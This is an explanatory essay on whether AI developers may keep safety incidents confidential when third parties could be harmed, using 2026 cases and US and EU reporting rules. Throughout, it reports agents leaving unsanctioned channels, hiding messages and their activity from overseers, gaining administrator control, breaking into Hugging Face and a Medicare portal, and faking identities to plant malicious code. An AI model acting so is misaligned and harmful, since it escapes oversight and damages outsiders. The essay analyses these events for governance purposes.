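# Whether confidentiality about AI safety incidents can be overridden by potential harm to third parties

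## What counts as an AI safety incident, and what keeping it confidential means

Confidentiality about AI safety incidents means that companies that build AI systems keep those systems' failures from outsiders. The companies usually learn of the failures first. Some failures could harm third parties, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that never agreed to bear the risk. People disagree about whether this possibility obliges the developer to disclose such failures.

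A developer reviewing the logs of an old training run might find that one of its agents (an AI system that can act by itself on a computer network) got into an outside organisation's servers and opened some files. Nobody at the developer knows of any damage, and the organisation does not know that anything happened. The developer can tell the organisation, report to a regulator, warn other developers, publish its findings, or say nothing, and it has to choose before it knows what effect the intrusion had.

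Developers do face this choice. An agent built by OpenAI breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and the company told the government a month after finding out, as Fischer and Presta recount in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

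### Incidents, near misses, hazards and misalignment

A *safety incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the safeguards around it, failed in a way that harmed someone or could have. For example, a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, and the patient takes it. A *near miss* is a safety incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent obtains a working password to a hospital's network but a monitor shuts it down before it logs in.

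In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, uses this wording and gives the example of a misspecified goal, one that fails to capture what the designers wanted. A hazard can exist in a system for years before it leads to any event.

*Misalignment* is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intended. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. When the model could not find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a file-hosting service and tried to cite that file, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Such misalignment may not endanger anyone. A safety incident can also happen without misalignment, for example when a filter against dangerous requests goes down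 and the model does what a malicious user asks.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines incidents more narrowly. It counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these is an "AI hazard". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats these definitions, and *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes near misses as hazards. So the hospital password is an incident on the wide definition and a hazard on the OECD's. A July 2026 report of OpenAI agents escaping their test environment was also filed as a hazard in the OECD's public monitor. The entry,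 titled *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, includes a machine-written explanation that no harm had yet occurred.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split across the field. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm done, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes any "near harm event".

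For the question of whom to tell, the wide definition works better. Whether the agent in the opening case did damage is a fact about the outside organisation's computers, and the organisation is best placed to check it. If only realised harm makes an incident, and developers need report only incidents, then the developer may wait for a finding that nobody will go looking for until it reports. (The OECD's idea of harm is at least generous: Perset and Aranda count an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property.)

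Labels of this kind have already determined who was told about an event. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company did not disclose it. It later explained, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had classified the wiki takeover as misalignment, but followed its security playbook when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's comparison with earlier behaviour assumes an answer to whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsettled.

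Security terms also fit these cases badly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that in ordinary security reporting, a malicious actor attacks a system and the system's operator is the injured party. Safety is about protecting outsiders from the system, so a company that conceals a break-in by its own agent is hiding harm to someone else.

### Four things called confidentiality

People use the one word for four quite different relations, and they differ in who, if anyone, has a claim to the developer's silence.

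| What goes by the name | To whom the developer owes it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about the company's own affairs | Nobody outside the company | The company |
| Contracts with partners and evaluators | The other party | Whichever party the clause protects |
| Promises to staff who report problems | The person who reported | That person |
| Promises to users | Each user | Each user, for their own data |

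A company's secrecy about itself is hardly confidentiality in the usual sense, since nobody confided anything. The company is protecting its own interests, often reasonably. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer risks by reporting: competitors may learn commercially sensitive details, its reputation may suffer, it may face lawsuits, and it may bear all this while its competitors stay quiet. The company can still choose to accept those risks and disclose without breaking a promise. An engineer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, however, owes the company her silence and is not free to publish the same information.

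Contracts are more complicated because each party can have obligations to the other. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited its scope to roughly the week of the breach, Fortune (2026) reported. If a clause stops an evaluator from discussing the developer's systems, it protects the developer, which can waive it in writing. The developer cannot waive a clause that protects a partner's trade secrets. A developer that cites a contract as its reason for silence should therefore also say whom the clause protects and whether anyone has asked them to waive it.

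Confidentiality promises to staff usually cover who reported a problem and leave the company free to describe the problem itself. Companies make these promises to encourage candour. Kris Shrishak argued in 2023 that published reports of near misses should contain nothing that identifies the reporter, who might otherwise withhold important details, such as whether a human made a mistake. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues reproduce his argument in a collection of sources on incident reporting. Developers have come to depend on such candour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of September 2026, sets up a process in which any employee may flag a case for review, as Gulf News explains in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A developer can usually publish an incident without identifying the reporter, but this is harder when, for example,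 only three people had access to the system and the account of what went wrong points to one of them.

Confidentiality can also protect users, because the logs that prove an incident may contain their conversations. This confidentiality already has exceptions. According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, ChatGPT conversations that suggest a risk of physical harm to another person may go to human reviewers, who may refer them to the police. Promises to users can also be a reason to disclose an incident. After a data breach at Mixpanel, a supplier of analytics software, OpenAI notified ChatGPT users who might have been affected and told them which kinds of data were safe.

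A developer that keeps quiet about its AI agent's break-in to protect its own reputation is not honoring a duty of confidence to anyone. Anyone who defends confidentiality by comparing it to a physician's duty to a patient has to identify someone to whom the developer owes a similar duty.

### Who might hear of it

*Notification* means telling the people affected by an incident, or a public authority, without telling the public. *Public disclosure* means telling everyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the choice of recipient as one of the basic decisions in any reporting system. The benefits and drawbacks of sharing the information both depend heavily on who receives it.

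The affected party can do the most with the least information. A short message with dates and addresses lets an organisation search its own records, change its passwords and warn its customers. The developer may then face a legal claim, and it loses control of the information because the recipient hasn't agreed to keep it confidential and may go to the press. Recipients also differ on when they want to be told. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October 2026 that some want "a really deep analysis" first and others want to know at once, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. He also said that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it may name them in public. That is sensible, but an organisation can make this decision only after somebody has told it what happened.

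A regulator can compare reports from several companies and notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, observe that developers generally know more than regulators about the risks of their own products, and they propose reporting as a way to narrow the gap. A developer that reports risks an investigation and perhaps a penalty. Kolt and colleagues add a less obvious drawback, which is that a duty to hand over the results of safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They also want any government recipient to have the technical competence to understand a report and the security to protect it. If the recipient has neither, the developer bears the burden of reporting and third parties gain little.

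Other developers may have the same flaw in their own systems, so warning them could protect people the first developer doesn't know about. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains models, envisages using its security bulletin to tell other developers about severe hazards, according to a passage from its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Such warnings also give competitors useful information. Kolt and colleagues would limit this by having incident reports describe the dangerous behaviour but omit the model's design and training data, and by giving reports only to developers that contribute their own. A more basic problem is that the company that shares bears the disadvantages while everyone else gets the benefits, as Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 in another of the texts that Stein-Perlman and colleagues collect. Even an honest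 developer will share too little if it considers only its own interests.

There is little dissent, at least in principle, about reporting incidents to regulators and other developers. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 76 per cent of 51 respondents strongly agreed that leading AI laboratories should report accidents and near misses to both, and a further 20 per cent somewhat agreed. However, it is easy to agree with a principle, and the survey question did not mention any drawbacks of reporting.

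Telling the public reaches victims whom no one has identified. It also lets outsiders test the developer's account, which may be incomplete. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Anthropic, another leading developer, missed one of its four incidents in its first scan, and argues that nobody can judge the behaviour of these systems from the cases that developers choose to publish. Public disclosure is likely to damage the developer's reputation the most, and the developer cannot take the information back. It also endangers third parties. Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn against sharing active security threats before anyone has fixed them, because a public report can serve as instructions.

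### The argument for silence

The case for keeping an incident confidential can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Disclosing the incident will damage trust, certainly and lastingly. (Factual.)
2. The harm to third parties that disclosure would avert is only possible. (Factual.)
3. A developer should avoid a certain and lasting loss in preference to a merely possible harm. (Moral.)
4. Therefore the developer should keep the incident confidential. (Moral, and dependent on all three.)

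The argument is incomplete without premise 3, which is easy to omit. Facts about which losses are certain and which are possible do not establish what anyone ought to do.

Premise 1 needs a good deal of evidence. It concerns *loss of trust*, meaning the loss of candour, cooperation or confidence that disclosure causes, but does not specify whose trust. Disclosure may make staff less candid, partners less cooperative or users less confident, but an email to one organisation's security team need not have any of these effects. The premise also assumes that silence would have preserved trust. According to NDTV, OpenAI acknowledged some of its incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. In such cases, the fair comparison is between trust after an early admission and trust after exposure.

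Premise 2 is true, but it is true of every warning. The relevant measure is the *averted harm*, the harm to third parties that disclosure would prevent, weighted by how much disclosure lowers its chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent left a stolen password where strangers could find it, that the chance of someone misusing it is 5 in 100, and that a warning would cut the chance to 1 in 100. The warning then averts a 4-in-100 chance of whatever harm the misuse would do. "Possible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a future event, such as misuse of the password, may or may not happen, or that the developer doesn't know whether something, such as damage from the original intrusion, has already happened. In the second case, a message to the organisation could help the developer find out.

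Premise 3 leaves out the size of the losses. Read literally, it would require a developer to risk a great many deaths to protect a little goodwill, so long as the deaths were unlikely. A defender of silence must either weigh the losses by size as well as likelihood, or explain why a duty of confidence should not be weighed against harm at all.

There are three competing views of the duty of confidentiality. On the *strict view*, a developer should keep confidences even when third parties may be harmed. On the *threshold view*, a developer must keep confidences unless the danger is serious, likely and preventable enough. On the *risk-creator view*, whoever creates a risk must tell the people exposed to it or justify keeping it secret.

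## When outsiders were told of the incidents of 2026

Outsiders learned of the best-documented incidents of 2026 after very different delays. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' break-in on the day it concluded that the agents were probably responsible. It took about a month to tell the Australian government about the incident involving the Medicare portal. It confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after independent researchers and Reuters had made it public.

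| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the affected party | When the public heard | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, though staff saw warning signs from late May | 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | May to late June or early July | Some staff probably by 21 June, leaders some weeks before September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
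| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | By November, exact date unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Unknown, but by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |

It is often hard to say when a developer "knew", because an engineer may notice odd behaviour weeks before anybody with authority understands what it means. How promptly OpenAI acted in July depends a good deal on which of these dates one counts from.

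### Two months of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was training models on tasks they sometimes could not finish with the tools they had. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents began in May to leave notes for one another in an internal service meant only for fetching software. By 26 May, some had used that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the unauthorised access at about that time.

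On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

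It is unclear how much the company understood at this point. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI executives, reports that the company discovered the messages and shut the exchange down in early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published three weeks later, reports that the message board was lost as a side effect of the repairs, and that the leaders handling the response had not realized the board existed. If they had understood the messages, they would have had a good reason not to restart the tests two days later.

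By 8 July agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and login details that its users had left exposed online, and copied private data and code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out.

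OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about strange activity in its own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that the two companies were looking at the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

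Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had disclosed the breach "the very next day". That is true counting from 20 July, but the disclosure looks less prompt counting from 27 June, when responders knew that agents under test were using a message board nobody had given them. OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office disagree more about blame than about the chronology. The Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack, while OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

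From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face dealt publicly with an intruder it had not identified. Its investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI had the agents' own records, which could show what the agents had taken and where they had put it. Some of the private data had ended up in public repositories, and Hugging Face could take the copies down sooner if it knew where to look. Its customers also had an interest in this. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report on the California lawsuit in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng.

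### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when OpenAI's agents found it. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They were working on timed web-search tasks and used the pages to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

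Outsiders know this because the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September. By their reckoning the first successful post dates from 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents responded by setting up backups. On 21 June visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco appeared on the site, browsing as people do. The editing stopped the next day. (Other accounts give a longer period: Engadget dates the activity from mid-May, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes of roughly two months.)

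The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff found the activity on 21 June and shut it down. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Many of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which proves little because anyone can choose a name. It is much stronger evidence that the accounts went silent within a day of a visit from the company's network. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own, but Nolan notes that it did not say what it had known or when.

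Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the matter for weeks and had kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, and a spokesperson told The Next Web or its sources that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. These denials cover only the lawyers, and executives can press staff to keep quiet without involving a lawyer, so both the employees and the company may be telling the truth.

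At least one public authority heard about the wiki from OpenAI. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from the company, but would not say when it arrived. It is not known whether the wiki's volunteers ever received a message. On 5 September OpenAI was still notifying parties affected "in less significant ways" by its models.

An early message would have helped the moderator. In June he or she was deleting pages by hand while unknown accounts put up new ones, and could not tell whether this was spam, a prank or an attack. OpenAI could have explained the posts in two sentences and stopped them at the source. After 22 June a warning to this site would have been much less useful, because the posting had ended. It would still have had some value, because the agents had also written to other open sites, including PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia, and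 the people who run such sites could have checked their own pages if they had known what to look for.

OpenAI treated another outsider quite differently in the same weeks. On 6 July, one day after it found that agents had taken over its internal software service, it told JFrog, the company that makes the product, about the flaw the agents had used. Security teams have an established practice for reporting flaws to manufacturers, but not for telling a hobbyist that a company's experiment has been running on his website.

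### Could disclosing the wiki activity have prevented the breach?

In both episodes, agents set up an unauthorised message board and used it to share ways around their restrictions. Critics of OpenAI's silence can therefore naturally complain that Hugging Face might have escaped harm if OpenAI had spoken up about the wiki.

If OpenAI had announced the wiki activity on 22 June, the day the posting stopped, the announcement would have come 19 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. For that to happen, the staff who visited the site would have had to understand what they saw and tell someone who could authorise an announcement. According to Reuters, the leadership learned of the wiki some weeks before September and kept it quiet during the aftermath of the breach. If that is when they first heard, no decision they made about disclosure could have protected Hugging Face, and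 the fault was that the news took too long to reach them.

It is also hard to see what Hugging Face would have done with the announcement. It would have learned only that some agents had filled a disused wiki with tips on cheating. Nothing in that would have indicated that Hugging Face was at risk, that its users' login details were exposed or that its software had flaws. Thousands of other companies would have had as much reason to worry.

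A warning about exposed login tokens would have been far more useful. On 13 May an OpenAI agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to search for a file. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity of 26 May was connected to the July breach. Even so, Hugging Face could have acted on a short note about the tokens by searching for exposed tokens and cancelling them. The July intrusion began with 14 exposed credentials that an agent found in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. A search in June might have found those credentials if they were already there. Cancelling them would have closed that route, though the agents had been persistent and might have found another.

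OpenAI's technical report does not establish when the 14 credentials first became public, or whether anyone at the company noticed the use of the tokens in May at the time. The internal team that saw agents on the internet in late May may not have known which sites the agents had visited. OpenAI could not have told outsiders about anything it had not noticed, though it could still be at fault for not looking.

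Disclosure might also have changed what OpenAI did. Somebody who has to explain the wiki to the public will want to know whether the agents are doing the same thing elsewhere. In late June they were, on a message board that was still running inside OpenAI's own systems, and by 26 June agents had administrator control of the service that hosted it. If the leaders who handled the outage of 4 July had recently read an account of agents organising themselves on a wiki, they might have recognised the pattern and kept the tests switched off.

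Later events give some support to this. Within two weeks of the Nightingale report, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Public exposure evidently can make the company examine its records quickly. By September, however, OpenAI was already under investigation and a major breach had already occurred. An announcement in June about a disused wiki would have put far less pressure on the company.

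The events of 27 June count against the idea. That day, responders had direct evidence of an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems, which was more alarming than anything on the wiki, and the advice was to carry on. OpenAI also maintains that it had already described early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and that it saw the wiki as another example. People who already saw this behaviour as a familiar research finding might well have seen one more example the same way.

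A public announcement about the wiki would probably not have prevented the breach. A private note to Hugging Face about the tokens would have had a better chance. The best chance was a conversation within OpenAI between the team that saw the message board in May and the people who restarted the tests on 7 July. That conversation would not have required telling anyone outside the company, although a firm duty to disclose might have forced it to happen.

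### The Medicare portal, Anthropic's exercises and some smaller cases

The value of an earlier warning is clearer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. In the intervening month, the government had no particular reason to examine the portal, so it could not close whatever gap the agent had used or check whether anyone with worse intentions had used it too. California's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, which may refer to this portal. If so, officials also lost a month when they could have checked whether any of that information had leaked.

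OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later, although a developer may want to be sure of its facts before it alarms a government, and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. The message went out six days after the Nightingale report. That timing can make it look as though exposure prompted the message, but it does not prove it, since OpenAI already had a programme of notifications under way.

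Anthropic's cases arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players hunt for a hidden piece of text in a practice system. Its Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, and they reached real systems. *Deviant Machines* counts four such incidents. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations. The fourth incident became public in September.

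The earliest of these events dates from April, so at least three months passed before the public heard. Without knowing when Anthropic found out, nobody can tell whether it withheld the information or had not noticed the events, which would be a different failing. Either way, the owners of the 15 machines most needed to know, because they could have removed the package right away. Until they were warned, it might have kept running.

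Public bodies can put outsiders at risk too. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with internet access deliberately switched on. According to *Deviant Machines*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. They invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so this was a near miss. Telling the maintainer promptly would still have been useful, because they could have rechecked other contributions from unfamiliar accounts.

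KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Meta has also found that its systems had hacked into places they should not have. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the Canadian AI developer Cohere said in October that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

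### The outside review and its limits

METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page review of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. Nobody outside OpenAI could have established this without access to its logs.

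Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had set the review to cover 7 to 13 July. That week suits a study of how the agents behaved, but it excludes nearly everything that bears on whether OpenAI should have warned someone sooner. It leaves out the team that noticed the message board in May, the wiki, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, the outage on 4 July, and the discovery and notifications of 19 to 21 July. The public's information on all of these comes from OpenAI and, since November, from the allegations of a state that is suing it.

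The review also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which went on after 13 July. The investigators had only a few days in the company's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the reviewers had a great many logs to read, but his complaint about the time they had to read them is stronger. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also wrote to OpenAI that the limited scope concerned him.

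David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR can study a developer's systems only while the developer lets them in, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply before they lose access. More days on site would not solve this problem, though an organisation that Hugging Face had chosen would not have faced it. Krueger did not claim that METR had softened any finding, and nothing in the public record suggests that it did, but readers of the review cannot check.

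In November OpenAI widened the access. Four organisations, including METR, will be able to examine internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Apollo Research, one of the four, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security or intellectual property. The assignments that ITPro lists cover the models and their safeguards, but not how quickly OpenAI warns the people its agents have affected.

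### Incidents the public had not heard about

By autumn there was good evidence that most incidents had not been published. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Casar and Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The wiki became known soon afterwards, followed by the six incidents of mid-September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reported.

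In its lawsuit of 16 November, California says OpenAI has admitted to the state's lawyers that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, citing NBC News, reports that the company had made 27 of these incidents public, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) gives 28. On either count, the public knew of about a third at most. According to KPBS, the total also exceeds what outside researchers had found.

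No court has tested the state's claims, and the figure may include incidents that affected nobody outside OpenAI, since "lost control" could cover an agent that strayed only within the company's own network. Victims may also have known about incidents that were never publicised. OpenAI says that it notified affected organisations, and according to Inc. Russia's account of the suit, it contacted dozens of them, mostly about cases that had never become public. Some of those cases involved personal data belonging to the organisations' employees. In the replies that KPBS and The Vanguard USA quote, OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri does not dispute the figure, but objects that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

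The state also complains that it cannot get the details, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, even a regulator with subpoena power could not check how many of the 80 or more incidents involved a third party, or how long each third party waited to be told. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

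Outside researchers can fill only some of the gaps. The Nightingale Collective succeeded because the agents had written on a public website that kept a history of its deleted pages. *Deviant Machines* also cites an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents on ordinary data-gathering tasks were probing public data providers for weaknesses when normal requests failed. That was two months before the first event in OpenAI's chronology of the Hugging Face breach. Such research can detect agents that leave traces in public, but an agent that enters a company's private network leaves its traces in that company's logs, which nobody will check without a reason.

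Developers' own searches can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first scan did. So the industry's true total may be well above what companies have admitted, even to regulators. OpenAI looks worst in these figures partly because investigators have questioned it the most.

State officials have tried to find out more. In the summer, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California opened a formal investigation in September. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and several other AI companies over signs that agents had entered banks' networks. Her office has not named the banks or the other companies, and it has not charged anyone. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent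 tự hành* reported that the office is collecting access logs from the banks. It may therefore be able to date any intrusions without relying on what the developers choose to hand over.

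## What developers are obliged, or have promised, to report

American law did not clearly require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach, let alone the smaller incidents of 2026. Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to report "critical safety incidents" to state officials. Only California's SB 53 was in force in 2026; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that all three laws define the term identically.

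Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does.

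| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
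| Illinois, SB 315 | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General; in the 24-hour case, the police or a public safety authority | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

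New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to copy California's 15-day deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated a 72-hour deadline instead and added the words about reasonable belief. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final version, which she signed in March 2026, kept the shorter deadline. The reasonable-belief trigger may matter more than the number of days. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for two months before the company concluded that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a developer in that position can argue that it has not yet "discovered" anything, but would find it harder to argue that it had no reasonable belief.

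The fines are small. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gives the amounts for New York, and Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, gives the same amounts for Illinois. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. An earlier draft set the maximum fine at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

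The European code has the tightest deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches better than it fits most of what the American statutes cover. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models that a company is still testing and has not put on the European market, and one of the two models behind the breach was unreleased. The Commission received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but has not said under which rule.

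### The four categories of critical safety incident

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and somebody is injured or killed as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes "death or bodily injury".
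4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second and fourth categories depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.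 The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, uses the same thresholds.

The first three categories require someone to have been harmed, so they exclude every near miss. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have nothing to report under the first category until someone was hurt. If an agent did $900 million of damage to a hospital chain's computers, the developer would not have to report it under the second. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would hear about harm on the required scale anyway, so a duty to report it adds little to what they know.

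The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements and find room for doubt in each.

Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the agents deceived the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But they may also have simply been using every available means to solve the task, and if deception requires intent, it is hard to establish in a machine. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to conceal what they were doing. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (Korea Times, 2026) has since reported that they did. This strengthens the case for deception, but the statute requires deception of OpenAI, and the agents may have been hiding their activity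 only from the organisation they had broken into.

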